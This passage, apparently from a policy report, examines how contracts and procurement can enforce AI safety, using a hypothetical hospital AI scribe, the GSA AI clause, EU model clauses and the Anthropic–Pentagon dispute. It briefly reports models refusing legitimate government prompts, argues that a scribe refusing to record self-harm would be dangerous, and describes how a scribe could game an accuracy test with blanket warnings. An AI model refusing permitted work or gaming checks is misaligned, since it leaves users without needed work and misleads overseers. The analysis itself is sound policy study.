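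Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, the clause also requires it to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor while the old model is still running. The minimum period is 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The June 2026 draft instead required 30 days' notice before a contractor added or replaced a model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Access is more useful than notice alone, because a buyer can test the new model before depending on it. But Zava points out that requiring "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access.

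The period would also be tight for a hospital. Checking 500 notes at 20 minutes each takes 167 hours. If each clinician could spare two hours a week, Fernhill would need 20 clinicians to finish in 30 days and 39 to finish in 15. Fernhill would also need its recordings and scoring method ready on the first day, because a buyer without a prepared test can do little with the period.

When another company retires the model, the contractor's duties are lighter. The contractor has five business days to pass on the notice and must make best efforts to provide the successor model once it becomes available. In the Anthropic example, a contractor could have told the government as late as 7 October. That would have left 54 days, four fewer than Fernhill's test would take if only ten clinicians were free for two hours a week.

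The government may also run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. It can test the system as the contractor has configured it for users, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the testing tools. This addresses the problem of the 150-word note, because the test would use the same settings as the clinic. But automated tests suit questions with known answers better than clinical notes, so a hospital would probably still need clinicians to check the results.

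### Who else the clause binds

A contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. It must also pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI. It can show compliance partly by collecting attestations from these subcontractors, which reintroduces self-attestation one level down the supply chain.

The flow-down clause applies only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia argued for this during the consultation, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This makes sense for confidentiality, since a company that never receives the data cannot leak it, but it works less well for safety behaviour, which depends heavily on the company that trained the model. If a scribe vendor rents a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer handles the data and the clause should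 apply to it. If the vendor instead runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer may never see any government data and would have no duties, even if its training caused the omissions.

*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association of federal suppliers, pointed out that most contractors integrate or use models they do not control. GSA's final version keeps the contractor responsible for carrying out the clause but requires only best efforts in vetting its subcontractors.

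The clause generally takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting terms of service, including those users accept by clicking a button. Without such a rule, a vendor could promise a right to test in the contract and forbid testing in its online terms. Fernhill would have to negotiate the same protection for itself.

| Term in the GSA clause | Concerns data or behaviour? | What the contractor owes |
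|---|---|---|
| Notice of a harmful change | Behaviour | Notice within seven days of identifying it |
| Access to the successor model | Behaviour | Reasonable efforts |
| Tools for testing the live system | Behaviour | Best efforts |
| Accurate and objective answers | Behaviour | Reasonable efforts |
| Record of an AI agent's steps | Behaviour | A summary of what the system records |
| Service providers' access to government data | Data | Access only as far as the work requires |
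| Deletion when the contract ends | Data | Permanent deletion, with written documentation |
| Notice of a material violation | Both | Notice within 72 hours |
| Flow-down | Both | The same terms for subcontractors that handle government data |

The duties on data are mostly firmer than those on behaviour. One practical reason is that a contractor can delete a file and document the deletion, but no developer can promise that a language model will always be accurate. A contractor could still promise a maximum error rate on an agreed test. The accuracy term contains no such figure, which leaves more room for interpretation. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who worries that an administration could interpret the accuracy wording broadly to serve a political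 agenda. That wording replaced most of an earlier and more disputed reference to "unbiased AI principles".

The fourth premise therefore holds only in part, even for a buyer as large as the US government. Agencies can still test after a change of model, but the clause does not require the new model to meet any particular level of performance. The clause is less than two months old, so it is too early to know how often agencies will use their rights.

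### The EU's model clauses

The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI are a voluntary template for public buyers. The 2025 version has a full set of clauses for systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk and a lighter set for other systems.

Under the full set, the supplier manages risks throughout the contract, keeps logs, provides for human oversight and updates its documentation after a substantial modification. If the system stops meeting the agreed requirements, the supplier must correct it. The buyer can audit the supplier's compliance. The two sides specify the required level of accuracy and how they will measure it in an annex.

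A buyer could use that annex to fix the main weakness of the American clause. If Fernhill wrote "no more than two omitted allergies in 500 consultations" into it, the limit would still apply after a model update. But a buyer that doesn't know what to ask for may fill the annex with whatever the supplier suggests. The template also leaves liability, payment and acceptance to the main contract, so a supplier could agree to every AI clause and still owe very little if it broke one.

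The American clause is more specific about timing and access, while the European template lets the buyer set a numerical limit. A hospital could borrow from both, since a limit is of little use if the hospital can't test the new version.

### What ordinary contracts promise

A warranty is a promise about a product that gives the buyer a legal claim if the promise proves untrue. Software vendors often warrant that a product will work substantially as its documentation describes. This can be a weak promise for an AI scribe. If the documentation warns that drafts may contain errors and that a clinician must review them, the vendor can argue that the product worked as documented even when a draft omitted an allergy.

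Vendors also commonly limit their liability, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. For Fernhill that would be $900,000. If a patient had a severe reaction to a drug and won $2 million from Fernhill, the hospital could recover less than half from the vendor, even if the scribe was entirely to blame. The hospital would also have to prove that the omission caused the injury, and the vendor would point out that a clinician had signed the note.

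Private contracts are usually confidential, so there are few reliable figures on how often AI vendors warrant performance, cap their liability or allow audits. Public contracts offer some evidence. Kim and Kesari found that the state AI contracts they analysed were mostly boilerplate, with few provisions on fairness or accountability. Their count covers three states and does not measure how strong each provision was, but it suggests that a buyer who accepts the usual wording will get few terms about how the system behaves.

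An audit right is also less useful than it appears if it covers only the vendor. Fernhill's auditors could inspect the vendor's instructions and complaint records, but they would need the developer's permission to examine how it trained the model. A right to test the scribe's output would not depend on that permission.

### Which remedies a vendor would believe

If a vendor breaks a condition, the buyer can demand a fix, take a discount, suspend use of the product, end the contract or sue. The vendor will respond to a threat only if it expects the buyer to follow through and would lose more from that than from fixing the fault.

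Suppose an update makes Fernhill's scribe omit allergies, and a fix would cost the vendor $500,000. The contract has two years left. A 5% service credit (a discount on the monthly fee for poor service) would cost the vendor $3,750 a month, or $90,000 over the two years, so paying it would be cheaper than fixing the fault. If Fernhill ended the contract instead, the vendor would lose about $1.08 million in profit, at the 60% margin assumed earlier, so it should prefer to fix the scribe. With only six months left, it would lose $270,000 and might accept losing the contract unless it hoped for a renewal.

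But leaving is expensive for the hospital too. If each of the 300 clinicians lost six hours to retraining, at $150 an hour, that would cost $270,000. Connecting a new scribe to the patient-record system might bring the total to $400,000.

A threat to suspend the scribe may be more believable, depending on who pays. Suppose the scribe costs $75,000 a month and saves clinicians time worth $125,000. While the fault lasts, clinicians spend an extra minute checking the allergies in each note, which costs about $83,000 a month.

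| What Fernhill does | Monthly gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Uses the scribe and checks every note for allergies | −$33,000 |
| Switches it off and stops paying | $0 |
| Switches it off and keeps paying | −$75,000 |
| Uses the scribe and skips the extra checks | +$50,000, with the risk left to patients |

Whether or not the fee stops, the cheapest choice for the hospital is to keep using the faulty scribe and hope that nobody gets hurt. Stopping the fee makes switching the scribe off better than using it with careful checks, but if the fee continues, the hospital loses less by leaving it on. A vendor that expects its customers to keep using a faulty scribe has little reason to fear even well-drafted remedies.

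The US government has kept a strong version of this right. Under the final GSA clause, it can suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem. Its position on termination is weaker, because if it ends a contract over the contractor's breach, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order's value, or $225,000 on an order the size of Fernhill's contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. These requirements protect contractors from hasty decisions, but a buyer without a right to suspend might have to keep using a faulty product in the meantime.

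Federal buyers can also seek triple damages under the False Claims Act. The Act works best when a contractor must make a statement that can be proven false, such as MORSECORP's cybersecurity score. It would be much harder to prove that a contractor lied if it promised only "reasonable efforts" to make its model accurate. Fernhill could not use the Act to recover its own fees, but a vague promise would cause it the same difficulty in an ordinary lawsuit.

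### Reporting errors after the sale

A buyer can suspend a product only if it knows something is wrong. Contracts have long required sellers to report data breaches for this reason. The June draft of the GSA clause required notice of a data incident within 72 hours and daily updates after that, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026).

Errors in what a model writes are harder to fit into such a rule. A contractor that finds a data breach usually knows it is an incident, but a medical note that omits an allergy looks ordinary until someone remembers what the patient said. Under the final GSA clause, one dangerous answer would trigger the 72-hour notice only if it amounted to a material violation, which would be hard to argue when the contractor only has to make reasonable efforts at accuracy.

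Hospitals can also report to an outside body such as ECRI, which extended its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026. But this depends on staff recognising that the AI was at fault and taking the time to report it, and a report to ECRI does not oblige the vendor to act.

A contract can oblige the vendor to warn all of its customers when one of them finds a fault. Suppose fourteen hospitals use the same AI scribe, and each has a 10% chance of noticing a new fault in any month. If the vendor has to pass on every report, each hospital's chance of learning about the fault in the first month rises from 10% to 77%, assuming that the hospitals notice faults independently. The vendor might prefer to describe each report as a local problem, so the contract should define which faults it must tell other customers about.

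### Four clauses for the AI scribe

The clauses below state these points as terms Fernhill could negotiate. A lawyer would need to add definitions, and a vendor could satisfy the wording of each clause without making the scribe safer.

**A behaviour threshold**

> "Throughout the contract, in the configuration that the Hospital's clinicians use, the scribe shall omit no more than two stated allergies and invent no more than two examination findings in any test of 500 consultations under Schedule 2."

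The vendor must stay within the limit for the whole term. The limit allows a few errors because a test that allows none can fail a good scribe. The vendor could pass without improving the scribe by making it add "possible allergy, please confirm" after every drug that a patient mentions. The scribe would then omit almost no allergies, but clinicians would soon stop reading the warnings. Schedule 2 should therefore count false allergies as errors too, and the hospital should replace some of the recordings before each test.

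**A retest on change**

> "The Vendor shall give the Hospital 30 days' notice of any change to the model, instructions, filters or settings that could alter the text of a note, with access to the new version during that time. The new version shall not draft notes for patients until it passes the Schedule 2 test. If the old version is no longer available, no fee is payable until the new one passes. The Vendor may make an urgent safety repair at once if it tells the Hospital the same day."

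This is stricter than the GSA clause because the hospital can refuse the new version. The vendor cannot control when the developer retires a model, and may object on those grounds. The clause deals with this by stopping the fee, which gives the vendor a reason to choose a developer that announces retirements well in advance.

The vendor could get around the clause by calling every change an urgent repair, or by sending so many notices that the hospital stops reading them. Four full tests a year would cost Fernhill $100,000, or 11% of the contract. To reduce this cost, Fernhill could use the full test for a new model and a $2,500 check of 50 consultations for a small edit to the instructions. The smaller check would catch only a large drop in quality.

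**Incident notice**

> "If the Vendor learns, from any customer or its own checks, of an error in a draft note that could seriously injure a patient, it shall notify the Hospital within 72 hours, whether or not a clinician corrected the error. The notice shall identify the version and explain how to find other notes that may be affected. The Vendor shall check a random sample of at least 200 drafts each month."

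Without the last sentence, a vendor could comply by not looking for errors. Without the words about correction, it could blame every error on the clinician who signed the note. The vendor could still give the monthly checks to junior staff who find nothing, so Fernhill should occasionally recheck part of the sample. Checking drafts against recordings also requires keeping the recordings for a while, which patients may not want and the hospital's privacy rules may limit.

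**A right to switch off**

> "The Hospital may switch off the scribe, entirely or in any clinic, at any time and without the Vendor's help. The Hospital owes no fee while the scribe is off because of a failed test or a notified incident. If the fault remains after 60 days, the Hospital may end the contract, and the Vendor shall pay up to $400,000 towards the cost of moving to another product."

This clause would let Fernhill leave without bearing the cost of switching, so the vendor would have more reason to believe that Fernhill might leave. The vendor may respond by raising its price or refusing the clause. It could also supply an off switch that is awkward to use, for example one that cuts clinicians off from their old notes, so Fernhill should try the off switch during the acceptance test. The hospital also needs to decide in advance who may use it. A doctor who finds a missing allergy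 on a Friday evening should know whom to call, and that person should be able to turn off the scribe without waiting for a committee.

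## Which buyers can insist, and what they insist on

The argument's fifth premise is that enough buyers can and will refuse a product that fails a safety condition. Some buyers have too little power to refuse or never get the chance, and those with the power may use it for purposes other than safety. In 2026 the US military, one of the world's largest buyers, cut off an AI company for keeping two restrictions it wanted removed.

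### What gives a buyer leverage

A buyer has leverage when the vendor would lose a lot without the sale and the buyer would lose little. Large customers have more leverage because they bring in more of the vendor's revenue. Customers with a good alternative also have more because they can leave easily, though they lose some of that advantage once their staff depend on the product.

At the margin assumed earlier, Fernhill's vendor would lose $540,000 a year in profit if the hospital walked away. The hospital's loss depends on whether it has an alternative and whether it has already installed the vendor's scribe. It expects to be $600,000 a year better off with that scribe, after paying for it. Suppose a rival's scribe meets the hospital's safety condition and would leave it $550,000 better off, and that switching after installation costs $400,000.

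| When Fernhill walks away | What it does instead | Its loss in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing, with a rival available | Buys the rival's scribe | $50,000 |
| After installation, with a rival available | Switches to the rival's scribe | $450,000 |
| At any time, with no rival | Goes without a scribe | $600,000 |

A hospital's threat to leave is credible only if the condition is worth more to it than leaving would cost. If Fernhill values a low omission rate at $200,000 a year, it would reject a scribe with a high omission rate before signing, provided a rival was available. In the other two situations it would complain but keep the scribe. The best time to insist on a safety condition is therefore before signing the contract, while other bidders are still competing.

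Fourteen hospitals that buy jointly and refuse together put far more of the vendor's profit at stake than one hospital does. But each hospital still loses as much as it would alone if it has to go without a scribe. A group can make its members more willing to refuse by testing a second product in advance, so that they have an alternative.

### When a few developers supply the models

A buyer may have fewer real alternatives than bidders. If seven AI scribe vendors rent their models from two developers, a hospital that rejects one vendor over a fault in its model may find the same fault in several of the others.

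The hospital also has less leverage further up the supply chain. Suppose Fernhill's vendor spends 10% of its revenue on renting the model, so that $90,000 of the hospital's $900,000 reaches the developer. If correcting the fault would cost the developer $20 million a year, and the developer has the same 60% margin, customers would have to threaten to withdraw about $33 million a year in model spending. That would take about 370 hospitals of Fernhill's size. The vendor could make the demand itself, but with revenue of $50 million it spends only $5 million a year on models.

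The developer might correct the fault anyway if other customers wanted the same thing. Banks and law firms also dislike invented facts, but fewer customers share hospitals' concern about problems specific to medicine, such as confusing two drugs with similar names. If the developer did agree to a correction, it could reach every product built on the model, including those used by hospitals that hadn't asked for it.

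A vendor can more easily demand changes from a developer if its software also works with other developers' models. Fernhill could ask in its tender whether the vendor's software can switch between developers' models and how long a switch would take.

### AI that arrives without a formal purchase

A buyer also needs a chance to refuse. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build their own AI and depended on outside suppliers. Yet the researchers concluded that most AI reached cities without a competitive tender.

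| Route | Example | Why the city sets few conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Small purchase | A monthly subscription paid for with a city purchasing card | The price is below the limit that triggers a review |
| Free service | ChatGPT, or a free transcription tool | An employee accepts the vendor's terms online |
| Donation | Predictive policing software that Palantir gave to New Orleans | No money changes hands |
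| "Piggyback" contract | A contract that another government has already negotiated | The city often takes the terms as they are |
| New feature | An AI notetaker added to video-meeting software | The city signed the contract before the feature existed |

Spending limits are meant to let officials concentrate on the riskiest projects, but they work badly for AI because price is a poor measure of its risk. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool, much like an AI scribe, without proper consent for the data it collected, and could have passed residents' information to the vendor.

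Fernhill could lose control of its purchase this way. Its scribe costs $250 per clinician a month. If each department can spend $5,000 a month without approval, a department of 20 clinicians could subscribe on its own. Fifteen such departments would cover all 300 clinicians and spend $900,000 a year, as much as the hospital's contract, without setting any safety conditions.

AI features added to existing software are even harder to refuse. Several city employees told Johnson and colleagues that they had struggled to switch off AI features in essential software, although one city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the company's AI notetaker. Hospitals have the same problem, since most hospitals that use predictive models get some of them from the company that supplies their patient records software.

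These findings come from interviews, so they give no percentage for any route. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities. Small cities probably have even less oversight, because they have fewer specialists.

Three cities had set up an AI review separate from the purchasing process, which let them examine free and cheap tools as well. One city sends everything that involves a vendor, even donations, through a central review. Fernhill could similarly bar clinicians from recording consultations with software the hospital has not approved, whatever it costs.

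### Cities that ask, and vendors that decline

Even in formal purchases, city employees often felt they had little leverage. Vendors cited intellectual property to avoid answering questions in tenders. Some would not say how accurate their systems were for different groups of people, or whether they would train models on the city's data. Vendors already under contract refused to let cities opt out of new AI features.

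In one city, a vendor told an IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". City policy classed that as an unacceptable answer, and the director decided not to buy. This is the study's clearest example of a buyer doing what the fifth premise requires.

The city could refuse because its policy required an AI reviewer to approve the purchase. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. A hospital's safety officer could also be limited to advising if the department that wants the scribe makes the final decision.

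The refusal protected that city's residents from a product nobody could assess. Johnson and colleagues do not report that the vendor then disclosed its figures or improved its model, and losing one sale may not have given it enough reason to do either. They did not interview vendors about this.

Some vendors did cooperate. One seller of autonomous drones was open about their limits, and the city used this information to keep them from flying where they were less accurate. But the researchers heard many more stories of vendors that would not cooperate, and doubt that governments' purchasing power will lead the market to regulate itself.

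### The GovAI Coalition as a buyers' group

The GovAI Coalition tries to give local governments more influence by having them ask for the same things. Besides its FactSheet, it publishes a Vendor Agreement, an addendum that a city can attach to a contract. The agreement requires a vendor to plan for AI incidents, correct them when they happen, and give the government a way to monitor and audit the system's performance.

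Common wording gives a small city clauses it could not have afforded to draft, and lets a vendor prepare once for many customers. In the adoption condition, the coalition lowers F, the vendor's cost of complying, and raises s, the share of revenue that depends on compliance.

Both effects weaken if members ask for different things. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts of the coalition's templates that mattered most to them. If 60 of the coalition's 600 or so members kept the clause on audits, a vendor that refused it would risk losing only 60 customers. The vendor could also offer to accept all the other clauses if a city dropped that one, and a city that needed the product might agree.

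The templates also leave each city to sign its own contract and decide whether to reject a deal, so the group has less bargaining power than a single buyer with the same budget. Under cooperative purchasing, which Royall recommended after San Antonio's experience, the cities would combine their orders as well as share contract wording.

Cities that join an existing contract, a practice called piggybacking, often take its terms without renegotiating, so a weak first contract can spread to many cities. Strong terms could also spread this way. If the first hospital in a group negotiated an error limit and a right to retest, every hospital that joined later would get both without bargaining for them.

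### The Pentagon demands fewer restrictions

The buyers discussed so far wanted more safety than vendors offered. But in the best-documented dispute between a large buyer and a model developer, the buyer wanted the developer to remove restrictions that the developer considered necessary for safety.

Anthropic, an American developer, trains a model called Claude. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal trial court ruling, describes how the dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system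 could select and attack a target by itself.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract to buy AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk or invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth also said the department had "many other vendors to choose from", none of which had raised these concerns.

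Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a "lawful use" limit would not protect Americans enough.

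The Pentagon argued that military decisions belong to the government, and that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could disable or alter its model during an operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. The company has said this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

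Each side could therefore describe its position as the safer one. Anthropic saw the restrictions as keeping an unreliable system away from decisions to kill, while the Pentagon thought a model that stopped working mid-operation could get soldiers killed.

Hospitals can have good reasons to want fewer restrictions too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to change this. Similarly, an AI scribe that refused to record a patient's account of self-harm would be dangerous, even if the model's developer meant the refusal as a safeguard.

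### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Congress had assigned disputes under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington.

The San Francisco court ruled first, on 27 August 2026, and decided almost everything in Anthropic's favour. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not meet that definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair process beforehand.

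The Pentagon's conduct weakened its case. The Northern District of California noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The court also found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, and could not alter the model or shut it down once it was installed on military systems.

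On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court applied a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude, and that those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users.

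| | San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Does Anthropic meet the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why the Pentagon excluded it | To punish criticism | Because it refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

The majority held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. It read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Training a model to refuse certain requests fits that definition even if the developer means well.

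The majority gave little weight to the fact that Anthropic could not access an installed model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's answer that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not use models "trapped in amber". Fernhill depends on its developer in the same way, though the hospital worries that the next version will omit allergies rather than refuse an order, as the Pentagon feared.

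Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", so it should mean deliberate, deceptive subversion and should not cover a contractor that openly enforces the restrictions in its contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the law's legislative history contradicts the majority's reliance on a dictionary.

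The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the rulings leave to buyers and vendors

Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy from a company whose terms it dislikes. The San Francisco court said the department was free to choose its AI vendor, and Anthropic agreed. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

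The two sides disagree about what else a vendor may lose by refusing. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) speaks for a think tank that supported the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that a vendor creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses of a product the military relies on. On this view, the Pentagon must be able to keep Anthropic's model out of its other suppliers' products as well as its own purchases.

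The appeals court's ruling gives the Pentagon that power. Anthropic can still refuse a contract term, but if it does, it may also lose work as a subcontractor on the department's systems. The San Francisco ruling limited the power by blocking the government-wide ban and the order barring military contractors from any business with the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

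The extra penalty can be far larger than the lost contract. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, while its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million. An ordinary hospital can only withhold its own money, but a buyer that can also cut a vendor off from other customers has much more leverage, whichever way it wants the product to change.

Anthropic did not change its terms, even though the Pentagon was a large buyer and its threat was believable. Within hours of the break, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. A powerful buyer may therefore get what it wants by switching vendors rather than by persuading one to change its terms.

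### The "unbiased AI principles"

The US government has also used its purchases to influence what models write. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles":

- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
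- Ideological neutrality: the model does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas", for which the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work, but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. It also says that a vendor should pay the cost of removing its model if an agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the principles and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time.

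A hospital could want much of what the first principle requires. A scribe that marked a passage as uncertain when it could not hear the patient would be safer than one that guessed. The second principle is harder to turn into a checkable condition. Two reviewers can usually agree on whether a note omits a penicillin allergy, but they may disagree on whether an answer about immigration is neutral.

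The order avoids part of this difficulty by letting vendors show neutrality by disclosing, for instance, a model's standing instructions or test results. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to request documents such as usage policies and model cards, and to make sure users could report bad answers. A vendor can therefore meet much of the requirement with paperwork, as it can with many of the safety conditions that hospitals set.

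The General Services Administration included the principles in drafts of its AI clause but cut most of that language from the final version in October 2026. The remaining language requires only reasonable efforts to give accurate and objective answers, which is milder than the order. The clause's cap on removal costs is also milder.

The suppliers' objection that they do not control the models they sell applies strongly to neutrality, because a company can hardly guarantee that a model somebody else trained is neutral. The shorter wording also did not remove the civil liberties concern that an administration could use the requirement for political ends.

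The dispute over Claude shows why that worry is reasonable. The D.C. Circuit describes how Anthropic trains the model to respect values such as individual privacy and political freedom. One official could regard this as a safeguard and another as the developer's ideological judgement. A general phrase like "accurate and objective" leaves the choice largely to whoever is in office.

### When buyers want opposite things

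These cases support only part of the fifth premise. Some buyers can refuse, and some do. But the city that rejected a vendor over its secret figures had little recorded effect on the market, and the most powerful buyer used its power to demand fewer restrictions. Buyers' power therefore helps safety only to the extent that powerful buyers want safety, and the adoption condition has to count both the customers who demand safety and those who demand fewer restrictions.

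Suppose fourteen hospitals want an AI scribe to ask the doctor to confirm every allergy, and together they put $2.1 million of the vendor's profit at stake. A hospital chain that pays the vendor $10 million a year finds these questions annoying and threatens to leave unless they are removed, which puts $6 million of profit at stake. If the vendor can sell only one version, it will remove the questions.

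If a second version costs $500,000 a year to maintain, the vendor will keep both versions, and the fourteen hospitals will get the safeguard they asked for. If only two of them had insisted, with $300,000 at stake, the vendor would lose less by letting them leave. Small buyers may therefore have to act together even to keep a safeguard that a product already has.

Selling separate versions to different buyers weakens the argument's sixth premise, that vendors will improve the product for everyone, but it also limits the damage when a powerful buyer wants a safeguard removed. Anthropic supplied national security agencies with dedicated models called Claude Gov. The commercial version has a safeguard that can intervene when it detects harmful activity, while Claude Gov only records risk scores. Anthropic could loosen the safeguard for these agencies without removing it for its other customers.

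## Purchasing requirements compared with regulation

A vendor may drop a safeguard because its largest customer finds it annoying. If the law requires the safeguard, the vendor has to keep it whatever its customers want. But a law helps only if it covers the product, and in late 2026 much of the law on AI in health care was either being narrowed or not yet in force.

### The law in December 2026

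In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, such as AI that reads chest X-rays. The maker usually needs the FDA's permission before selling it. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images, and a clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. An AI scribe that only drafts notes is probably not a device either.

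The FDA revised its guidance on decision support software in January 2026. The previous version treated software as a medical device if it gave one specific recommendation. The FDA now generally does not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. More products can therefore reach hospitals without a federal review.

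In a discussion paper that sets no rules, the FDA (2026) has also asked for views on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper covers how independently a device acts and how much a wrong output would matter, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026).

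Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required vendors of certified patient-record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool in the software, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who paid for the tool, what data it learned from and how well it performs. In October 2026 ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, issued a rule called HTI-5 that removes this requirement. The requirement stays in force until 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

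The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk. Companies that supply AI for these uses will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The first of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The first group includes sorting emergency patients by urgency, and the original Act put many medical devices in the second.

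| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Does it apply to a scribe that only drafts notes? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | In force, with looser guidance since January | Probably not |
| Disclosures about predictive tools | In force until 28 December | Probably not, because it makes no prediction |
| EU high-risk duties | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Probably not |

For now, Fernhill's contract is therefore the main source of specific rules about what its scribe may leave out.

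### Who is covered

A law can protect patients even when their hospital did not think to ask for a safeguard. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Regulation of Certain AI* says that more than 96% of US hospitals use certified record software, so HHS's disclosure rule reached almost all of them, including those too small to negotiate.

But the rule covers only predictive tools that come with certified software. Manatt notes that it applies to a large language model only if a developer of certified software offers the model, and not to the AI that insurers use to approve or refuse treatment. The rule would entitle Fernhill to the 31 facts about a sepsis alert if it got the alert from its record vendor, but to none of them if it bought the same alert from a start-up.

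A buyer can set the same condition in its contracts for both products, however the law classifies the software. But the condition applies only to that buyer's purchases, so another hospital could buy the start-up's alert and receive only marketing material about it.

### What information a vendor must give

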